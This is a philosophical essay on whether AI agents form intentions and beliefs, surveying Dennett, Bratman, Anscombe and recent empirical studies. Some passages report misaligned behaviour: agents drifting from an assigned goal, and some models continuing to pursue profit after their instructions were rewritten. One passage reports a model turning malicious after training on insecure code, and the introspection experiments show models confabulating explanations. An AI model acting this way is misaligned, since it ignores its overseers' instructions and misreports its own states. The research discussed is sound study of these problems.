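The random draw often has little effect on which word comes next, because one word already has nearly all the probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. When a 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama was continuing its own replies, the median was 0.02. If only two words were possible, one of them would have a probability of about 99.7 per cent. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely words.

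The researchers also gave the model open-ended prompts, such as asking it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 replies to each of eight prompts, the chat model repeated the same few topics much more often than the base model did. When the researchers started its reply with a different topic, its later predictions became less certain. This suggests that the model had settled on a topic before the first word, although it may simply have a general tendency to name the same food.

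Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied when a model settles on a choice during its reasoning. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the earlier maze study, in a maze with a key and a locked door. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a move immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

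They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. The model typically reached it about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. When the model also announced its choice in words, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 520 tokens before the announcement.

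Every decision has a commitment point on this definition, because there is always a last change of preference. It is informative that the point comes so early, but a preference can be stable merely because nothing has challenged it. Okcu and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the move the model eventually chose had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to its second choice. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent.

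The model therefore resisted more when it was more confident, but never strongly. It's debatable whether the inserted sentence gave the model a reason to reconsider. A stranger's bare assertion would be a poor reason to change course, but this one appeared in the model's own reasoning, so it was more like a note in one's own handwriting.

In another experiment, the model's choice of move depended heavily on the written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues combined the description of one maze position with reasoning the model had written for a different decision. The model then gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move in that position only 0.13 to 0.17. Attempts to steer the choice by editing activations mostly failed.

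This weakens the objection from randomness. The random draw affects which words the model writes, but once written, those words influence every later step. Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" only as a name for their measurement and say it isn't evidence of intentionality.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

Many agents work from a written plan. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent using four language models. Agents fixed more problems when they had a standard plan, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. A poor plan was worse than none, which suggests that the agents were following it to some extent. The effect of the reminders suggests that a plan's influence fades, though people who are committed to a task also use reminders.

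Departing from a plan isn't always a failure of commitment. Under the scoring instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), if an agent explicitly revises its plan, the evaluator judges what follows against the new version, and extra attempts at a step don't count against the agent. Bratman similarly distinguishes reconsidering an intention from failing to carry it out.

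Research on goal drift tests whether agents keep to a goal under pressure. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of the problem, found that all the agents it tested tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt while something pushed them towards another goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. They measured drift as

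0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that serve the rival goal, and T is the whole budget. With 80 of 100 units in the first kind and 20 in the second, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it ran the fund from the start. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximising profit.

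In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

In both the takeover and this test, Qwen did what the record of earlier rounds would lead one to expect, so a tendency to continue a pattern could explain why it seems fickle in the first and stubborn in the second. The 2025 report also found evidence that drift comes partly from pattern-matching. Thirty rounds without drift are weak evidence of commitment, because a model that merely repeats itself would also pass. A committed agent should keep its goal under pressure and give it up when its instructions change. GPT-5.1 did both, and it also recovered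 from another model's drift.

That is reasonably good evidence that an agent can behave as commitment requires. It doesn't show that a single inner state is responsible, because the goal was in the instructions throughout and the model could have reread it each round. The results may also not carry over to other work, since a record of drift affected the models differently in a simulated emergency department.

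### Knowing without looking

In *Intention*, Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. Someone writing on a blackboard with their eyes shut knows what they are writing because they have decided to write it, while a bystander has to look. If the chalk breaks and a word is missing, the mistake is in the writing, just as a shopper whose list says butter makes a mistake in buying margarine. This is why "I didn't know I was doing that" rules out the question "Why?".

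Davidson objected to Anscombe's claim with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He may doubt that all ten are coming out, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. Anscombe's claim is more convincing for simpler descriptions of what he is doing, since he surely knows that he is writing.

A language model can usually say what it has been doing, but the record of its actions is part of its input, so it could be learning this from the record, as a bystander would. To meet Anscombe's condition, it would need to know in some other way. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a relevant experiment. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant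 to say that. It usually said the word was an accident.

The researchers then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations representing "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the planted reply. The model now tended to say that it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

The researchers tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. For comparison, they also ran trials with no added pattern and trials with a pattern for a different word. Adding the matching pattern significantly reduced how often the model called the word an accident, but only when they added it in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on the transcript. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller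 in many older Claude models.

The study's best-known figure comes from a different test, in which the model had to detect and identify a concept that researchers had added to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Opus 4.1 did this in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. Anthropic's released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept.

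Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar to the "bread" result in Llama. They started its reply to the open-ended food question with "Haggis is" and later asked it whether someone else had written the opening. In five subject areas, it gave the correct answer, that someone had, a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced its stored processing of the question with its processing of a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas they tried, they could also make the model deny having started a reply it had written freely.

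These models seem to retain information about what they were going to say and to use it when asked. But the replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the reply, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model apparently compared its earlier state with its words only when the question came up, whereas Anscombe was describing knowledge that people have while they act.

It's also unclear whether the retained state is an intention. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model checks the planted word against its earlier prediction of the next word. They call this prediction the model's intention because the assistant's words come from such predictions. Anscombe opens her book by distinguishing predictions from expressions of intention. Someone who says "I am going to be sick" is usually predicting it without aiming at it, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses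 an intention.

Other researchers doubt that noticing an added concept is self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model represents its own state or only reacts to an irregularity and reports it. It also describes Lederman and Mahowald's objection that models notice something odd but can't reliably identify the concept.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against that. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model detected added concepts 0.3 per cent of the time by default, but 39.9 per cent of the time after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The model's answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model did better than guessing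 but was often wrong.

The "bread" experiment is less open to the objection about irregularities, because adding a different word's pattern is also irregular but didn't have the same effect. The experiment may still show only that the model checks for a match. Nobody has yet shown that a model knows what it is doing because it has decided to do it.

### The first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines can't act because they can't form intentions. Berkich sets out her argument and replies to it in *Machine Intentions* (2018).

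1. To be an agent, something must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines can't have such a perspective.
4. So machines can't be agents.

The second step comes from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. Baker added that no name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. For the third step, Baker argued that programs only transform information by rules, and that someone can have any amount of third-person information about themselves without realising "that's me".

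An agent might likewise read a log showing that process 4127 deleted a developer's files and not realize that it is itself process 4127. An engineer could add "you are process 4127" to the agent's instructions. Baker would say this helps only if the agent already understands what it is to be the one addressed.

Berkich's main reply is that Castañeda's account of intention is too demanding. Davidson's early account requires only a want and a belief that cause the action in the right way, and neither includes the thought "I shall". Baker could answer that the belief must be about the agent itself, since the agent believes it will get what it wants by acting. Berkich responds that a system can represent itself without being self-conscious. He imagines a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree, and who would probably be eaten if he first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb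 this tree".

Baker later made a similar concession. A dog that wants a bone and remembers where it buried one will dig there, acting from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker called this a rudimentary first-person perspective and distinguished it from the robust kind that only persons have.

Berkich also argues that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It suits a clockwork toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc, but a learning machine is more like a car that cuts new notches when it hits an obstacle. His real-world example is the Mars rovers, which received a destination from mission control but mapped the ground and chose their own routes. This reply is weaker because the facts a rover gets from its cameras are still third-person facts, even though no programmer supplied them. The gap Baker describes is between third-person facts and the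 thought "that's me".

I think the reply based on Davidson succeeds, at least for simple intentions. But as Berkich admits, someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires. Baker's original argument may hold for intentions about oneself as a person, such as resolving to become more patient.

Language models may have something like the dog's perspective. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models process their own and one another's answers, and each was more certain of the next word in its own. They found almost no sign of this effect in the smallest models or in a base model. The larger chat models therefore respond differently to their own words without needing the word "I", though they may only be recognising their own style.

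### Does intending require consciousness?

Of these arguments, only Baker's early one explicitly makes consciousness a condition of intending. As Berkich reconstructs it, a first-person perspective requires awareness of one's thoughts as one's own, which requires self-consciousness. In the 1990s, Searle made the related argument that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

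Keshet's position on consciousness is less clear. The argument requires states that are meaningful for the system itself, and Keshet cites the lack of evidence that models have a first-person perspective. But Keshet stays neutral on what makes a state meaningful in this way. If it takes experience, the argument needs consciousness after all, but if some kind of function is enough, a network might have that function.

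Davidson's and Bratman's theories don't mention experience, and Anscombe's condition is about how agents know what they are doing, not what doing it feels like. Berkich thinks it would be daft to claim at present that there is something it is like to be a robot, but he doesn't think that rules out simple machine intentions. So a person could consistently hold that a network intends to delete a folder and feels nothing. Someone who rejects that combination has to explain what experience adds to a state that already settles and guides conduct.

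### Two copies with opposed tasks

Suppose Maria and Tom use copies of the same model to haggle over a van by email. Maria's copy has instructions to sell it for as much as possible, and Tom's to buy it for as little as possible. If the copies intend anything, one intends a high price and the other a low one, so whatever has the intention must differ between them.

When two negotiators with incompatible goals run on the same weights, the weights themselves don't have the negotiators' intentions. If they had both, they would intend two incompatible outcomes, which is irrational on Bratman's theory, yet neither negotiator is behaving irrationally. At most, the weights have a tendency to pursue whatever goal the instructions give.

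The hardware doesn't fit either. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that one processor may handle many conversations at once, and that a provider may send successive messages from one conversation to computers in different places. The same chip could be helping both the seller and the buyer of the van.

If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, we correctly count one buyer and one seller. Chalmers takes a view of this kind in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, which have what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, the philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he thinks is too little to make a lasting individual.

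Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript from one step to the next. A Llama model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of stored information for every earlier position, so the calculation at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The planned word "rabbit" in the rhyme study depended on such links. This is a good answer to Birch, although a large flow of information doesn't by itself make an individual.

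The case is harder if the provider replaces the seller's model at noon, because the new model has to process all the emails again and form its own internal states. On Chalmers's view, the same seller can continue, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over. The goal of a high price would probably survive because it is in the instructions, but a plan that the old model had formed and not written down might be lost.

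### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same replies, so apparently it never settled on one. On this account, Maria's copy intends to get a high price only in the way an actor playing Macbeth intends to kill Duncan.

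But Duncan gets up after the performance, whereas Maria really does sell her van. If her copy keeps finding ways to raise the price, calling this role-play may explain where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't show that the aim is only pretend.

Later training may also have changed the relation between a model and its usual character. Beckmann and Butlin describe the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2026, in which a base model learns to imitate many characters because that helps it predict text, and further training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the usual choice. Asvin G. and Lindsey think the model also moves from simulating the assistant towards acting as it, because developers train it on the assistant's words in particular and often score the results. Their finding that chat models settle on a topic in advance fits this view. But the models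 named the topic straight away, so the result doesn't show that they could keep an object in mind through twenty questions.

There is also evidence that characters correspond to something inside the network. In one case Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to half of the unrelated test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. The training had apparently brought out a general character. In their own experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a Qwen model had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine", and shifted its stored activations for its earlier replies towards the assistant character. The model then called itself a language model in all ten trials.

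The van example shows what is wrong with identifying the agent with the character. Both copies are playing the helpful assistant, so if that character is one individual across all its conversations, it intends both prices. The character could fairly be described as having the single aim of helping its user, like a firm with a lawyer on each side of a dispute, but the intention to get a high price still belongs to only one of the conversations. Beckmann and Butlin also consider limiting each individual to one character within one conversation, which gives the right answer here.

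A single conversation can also contain opposed aims. If Maria asks a model to write a scene in which two people haggle over a van, the buyer and the seller want different prices. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles like these from the deeper character that plays them. For example, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. So the assistant may intend to write Maria's dialogue, and the hagglers' intentions are fictional.

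*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that if having a mind depends on fitting a pattern of interpretation, characters can have minds and can persist even when several models take turns producing them.

By contrast, Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that a chatbot's only basic desire is to play a "chat game" by giving suitable replies. On that view, Maria's and Tom's copies want the same thing, and their haggling is just moves in the game. Frankish's reason is that a chatbot only produces text, whereas people's words are part of a much wider range of behaviour. This reason applies less well to an agent that can transfer money and arrange for someone to collect a van.

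Longer jobs give a reason to count an agent's tools and files as part of the agent. Suppose Maria's copy writes "don't accept less than 6,000" in a notes file, and the conversation ends overnight. The next morning, the model opens the file in a new conversation and continues to hold out for that price. If each conversation is a separate agent, the first one's intention has ended and another agent has adopted its policy. It's more natural to say that the agent Maria set up still intends to get at least 6,000, because the decision still governs what it does. The file doesn't intend anything by itself, any more than a shopping list does. If someone changed the figure to 4,000 overnight, the agent would probably accept 4,000 in the morning without noticing that it had decided otherwise.

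## The intentional stance and whether useful ascriptions are true

The agent selling Maria's van wants at least 6,000, so she can predict that it will turn down 5,000. She doesn't need to know whether that aim belongs to a conversation, a character or an agent that includes its notes. Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions like hers. He came to hold that if they work reliably enough, the system really has the beliefs and desires we used to make them.

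### One chess move, predicted three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess-playing computer to introduce three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. Suppose the computer could take your knight, but you would then take its rook.

From the design stance, you work through the program, assuming it runs properly. Suppose it counts a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, looks at its own move and your reply, and picks the move with the best balance. Taking the knight would lose the rook, for a balance of 3 − 5 = −2, while a quiet move comes to 0, so it will leave the knight alone.

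To predict a chess computer's move from the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to its parts, following the electricity from your keystroke through every circuit until a move appears. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would take a hopeless amount of labour. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, you can't predict from the program or the rules of chess that a computer with a loose plug won't make a move.

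From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. Such a player wouldn't swap a rook for a knight, so you again predict a quiet move, this time without knowing anything about the program or the wiring. Dennett thought this was the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program.

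The two stances can give different predictions. If the program looked only at its own move, it would score taking the knight at +3 and take it. Your prediction from the intentional stance would be wrong because you assumed that the program could see your reply. You could correct it by assuming that the program has less foresight, as you would with a beginner. Dennett's general method is to start by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, ascribe to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and revise downwards when it behaves less rationally than you expected.

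At this stage, Dennett claimed only that the method was useful. He wrote that we will make the same predictions whether we call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs" or "information complexes".

### From usefulness to truth

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that a system this strategy reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, to really believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

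One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. A lectern behaves like a rational agent that wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett replied that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up its beliefs to fit. With people and chess computers, the interpretation lets us predict behaviour that we have no other practical way of predicting.

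That reply seems to make belief depend on the observer. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, imagined Martians who could predict people from particle physics alone. If something has beliefs only because we aren't good enough at physics to do without them, then from the Martians' point of view we have none. Dennett answered that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but might not notice that countless other movements, by any number of other people, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

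Dennett also imagined a Martian and an Earthling overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the Earthling did it with so little information.

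In *Real Patterns*, which gave this defence its usual name, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete listing. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking an object apart won't reveal its centre of gravity, but statements about where it lies can be true or false.

The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar position from engineering. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) holds that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. Such an ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thought ascriptions were most straightforward for machines with a known structure,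 such as thermostats, and most useful for machines whose structure people know little about. Large neural networks are now in the second group, so ascribing beliefs to them could be very useful but is hard to check.

In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy added that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. Demanding a definition that works in every conceivable situation will destroy the concept without showing that anything was wrong with its ordinary use.

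Suppose someone says that the chess program left the knight alone because it wanted to keep its rook. This could be a useful fiction, like the remark Dennett quotes from an electrician that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. It could describe a real pattern, in that the program makes moves that save its rook in many different positions and on any hardware. Or it could name an internal state that represents the loss of the rook and causes the program to choose another move. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) contrasts Dennett with Jerry Fodor, who thought that everyday psychology predicts people so well because beliefs and desires exist as distinct structures in their brains.

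Different discoveries would count against each reading of the claim that a chess program is trying to protect its rook. If the claim is a useful fiction, the only reason to drop it would be that it had stopped being helpful. If it describes a pattern in the program's play, it would be false if the program gave away its rooks in unfamiliar positions. If it describes an inner cause, it would be false if nothing inside the program represented the loss of the rook, however well the program played.

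### Thermostats, lookup tables and rival aims

McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false.

Dennett replied that the thermostat's beliefs are hardly about anything. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its organisation ties it to heat. He then imagined giving it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It would also buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything but heating a room. Eventually only one interpretation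 of its states is practical, and Dennett says that by then it has beliefs about heat.

This makes having beliefs a matter of degree, with thermostats near zero. It is a reasonable answer to Searle, but the lectern is still a problem. Dennett excluded it because we could already predict it without ascribing beliefs. An engineer can predict a thermostat that way too. If that excludes the thermostat, it also excludes us, because the Martians can predict us from physics alone. To be consistent, Dennett has to count the thermostat as a very poor kind of believer, which he does.

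The philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its makers have listed every possible conversation up to a certain length and written a sensible reply for each point. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but it would only be finding the right entry and printing it. If belief is nothing more than reliable predictability, the machine has beliefs, which most people find absurd.

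Such a machine couldn't exist. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^100, or 10^300, strings of 100 words, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So anything that really behaves like a person must produce its replies without storing them all in advance. Dennett argued that his test, although it mentions only behaviour, severely limits what the inside of a true believer can be like. This is a good reply about the systems we will actually meet, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle, because the imaginary table still passes the test. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner causes can say that the table has none, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

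A small network can start as a lookup table and later learn a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training, the network got every sum it had seen right and most others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Later it also got new sums right. When the researchers examined it, they found that it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding them as rotations, and that it had discarded the memorised answers. For most of the training, its answers to the sums it had seen did not show which method it was using.

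Another problem is that rival interpretations can fit the same behavior. Suppose a calendar assistant books every meeting in the morning. It may want to keep the afternoons free, or it may want to get meetings over with early. A week with no free mornings would show which, because only an assistant with the second aim would readily book the early afternoon. New situations can break most apparent ties in this way. The CoinRun agent, for example, seemed to want the coin until researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it.

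But if two interpretations fit equally well in every possible situation, Dennett gives the same answer as he does about rival functions: no further fact decides between them, since both patterns are real. He thinks this matters in theory but hardly ever in practice, at least for people, whose behaviour is so complex that two very different interpretations will almost never fit equally well. Someone who believes in inner causes might reply that the assistant could contain a state representing free afternoons and none representing early meetings. If so, changing that state should change some bookings, and the two interpretations would then make different predictions about the altered assistant. If both interpretations still fit equally well after such changes, it would be very hard to distinguish this from a case where no fact decides between them.

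### When an explanation can't do without agency

The philosopher Christian List uses Dennett's method but draws a more realist conclusion from it. For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance makes something an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats this predictability as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

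1. If the best explanation of something requires us to suppose that a property is present, that is evidence that the property is real. We believe in gravity and electromagnetism for this reason.
2. We can't adequately explain what some AI systems do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals.
3. So there is evidence that those systems really are agents.

The second premise needs more support than the convenience of talking about a network's goals. People may talk this way only because they can't follow billions of multiplications, and someone who could follow them might not need to mention goals.

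List answers that an action is best explained by the facts that make a difference to it. When a committee member raises an arm to vote "yes", the exact state of their neurons is too detailed to be the explanation. The arm would have gone up under many other neural states as long as the person intended to vote "yes", and it would have stayed down without that intention. If an AI system's actions likewise change when its goals change, but not when only lower-level details do, its goals explain the actions better than its algorithm does.

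This suggests a test. Raising the minimum price in the instructions to Maria's agent should change which offers it accepts, while rewording the instructions without changing the price should make no difference. If a trivial rewording changed its decisions, the goal would explain them poorly. The strength of List's argument for a given system therefore depends on the evidence that the system is stable in this way, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter for any current system.

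List also argues that an agent needs alternative possibilities and control over its actions, and that a system with both has free will in a practically useful sense. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that this confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. On this view, responsibility requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of one's values, and that ability requires consciousness. The paper also warns that developers could escape blame by pointing to the agency of their systems.

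That warning is a reason to be careful with the words "free will", but it isn't evidence about whether a system is an agent. The critique allows for systems with functional autonomy, and List's argument about agency needs little more. The critique is a stronger objection to his step from agency to free will, because an agent could pursue a goal skilfully without being able to question it.

### Language models as believers

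*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, asks whether language models meet the standards of two philosophical traditions. For interpretationists such as Dennett, a system must behave in ways that are best explained by beliefs and desires. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske require internal states that represent the world and play the right role in producing behaviour.

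A language model might fail the interpretationist test because it only produces text, which seems like a narrow range of actions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They discuss experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, ChatGPT running GPT-3 made more generous offers as the proposer. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it demanded less as the responder after playing the proposer.

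A player who had learned what it is like to receive a bad offer might behave in this way. A model might also do so because the earlier game was still in its context and affected the numbers it wrote later. Programming agents provide better evidence, because they break a large job into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an agent in a simulation whose conversations over a day lead up to a party. Unless the agent has the goal of holding the party, little connects the conversations or explains how the party came about.

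Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about such agents. The agents get their goals from users, they typically start each session without memories of the last, and training seems to give them shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a unified set of values. The first reason is weak, since an employee can adopt an employer's goal and really pursue it. Without memory between sessions, an agent's beliefs would be short-lived, but they could still be beliefs.

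Instability is the most serious problem. If a slight change of wording changes what a model does, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each session might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess never wanted to write poetry. Or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them all. The second reply risks repeating the mistake about the lectern. "It wants to please" would fit almost any answer unless someone specified in advance what would please a particular user, then checked the model's answer against that.

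The representationalist test looks more promising. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and taught it to label the position of the 1. Even when the examples covered only northerly or easterly positions, GPT-3 could label southerly and westerly ones. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole system of directions. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to apply them to a grid.

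But a map isn't a belief unless it guides what its owner does, so stability still matters. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but that the evidence on whether they have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They suggest varying the prompts in strategic games to see whether a model's plans stay stable. They also expect representationalists to get an answer sooner, because researchers can examine everything inside a model but have seen far less of its behaviour than of people's.

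### Starting from ordinary observations

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think that this approach starts in the wrong place. They begin with the everyday observation that people ask ChatGPT questions and it understands and answers them, rather than with a theory of belief to test the model against. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another. On these assumptions, something that answers questions and makes suggestions must have beliefs about the subject and goals in replying, and further inferences of this kind lead to the whole mind of a "complete cognitive agent".

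They accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is close to the redescription fallacy, and they compare it to arguing that Michael Jordan is a basketball player and therefore just a basketball player. The second is treating bizarre mistakes as proof that a system has no mind. Small children make things up and walk off in the middle of conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

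Both points are correct, but they only remove objections. The positive argument depends on what "answers" means. In one sense, a recorded message answers a caller's question about opening hours without having any beliefs, and an observer can easily see that ChatGPT does at least that much. The assumptions that lead from answering to believing and wanting are plausible only if "answers" has a richer sense, in which someone answers because they have understood the question. The sceptic doubts that ChatGPT answers in this sense. Cappelen and Dever argue that such descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence, but people could mean the descriptions literally and still be wrong.

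Shevlin sorts the positions into three frameworks. The first treats models as mindless machines. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes this view, holding that a language model contains no beliefs, feelings or intelligence, and that people instinctively credit it with them. Shevlin argues that a complete description of a model's calculations wouldn't support this conclusion, because a complete description of the brain's neurons wouldn't show that people have no beliefs.

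People apply some mental concepts only to states produced in a particular way, which gives the framework some support. Some people have no mental images but can still judge whether two drawings show the same object rotated. We say they do this without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery. Pain and nausea may similarly require particular bodily processes. Shevlin thinks belief and desire depend less on the underlying mechanism, and so are more likely to apply to machines.

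Shevlin's second framework treats a model's mental states as mere role-play. This fits some of what models say about themselves. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending business, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We understand this remark better as performance than as a plan. But we can usually predict fictional characters because an author or actor with real beliefs is working out what they would do. If nothing in a language model has beliefs, it is puzzling that the role-play stays coherent while the model searches the web and cooperates with other agents. Shevlin allows that imitation of human writing might explain this for early models, which often switched abruptly between voices, but finds that explanation less convincing for current assistants.

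The third framework treats models as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. One objection is that chess computers would also qualify. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only the game, while a language model can combine information from almost any subject and use it to act. Beliefs may also vary along several dimensions, such as how readily they respond to evidence and how widely they inform other thoughts. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't ask where the real relative has gone. If their conviction can be partly a belief, a language model's states might be too. This is the most plausible of the three frameworks, provided that its supporters say which dimensions a particular model scores well on, since otherwise they could excuse almost any failure by calling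 the agent minimal.

### Where to look for beliefs

Many researchers hope to find beliefs by looking inside the network. Friedman and Duede describe four standards that philosophers have proposed for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should generally be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. One early probe did well on ordinary statements but failed on those containing "not", so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. Later probes overcame many such problems.

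Friedman and Duede argue that even a reliable probe of this kind couldn't distinguish believing something from accepting it. Bratman defined accepting something as treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent but privately believe otherwise. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what a person accepts also depends on what is at stake.

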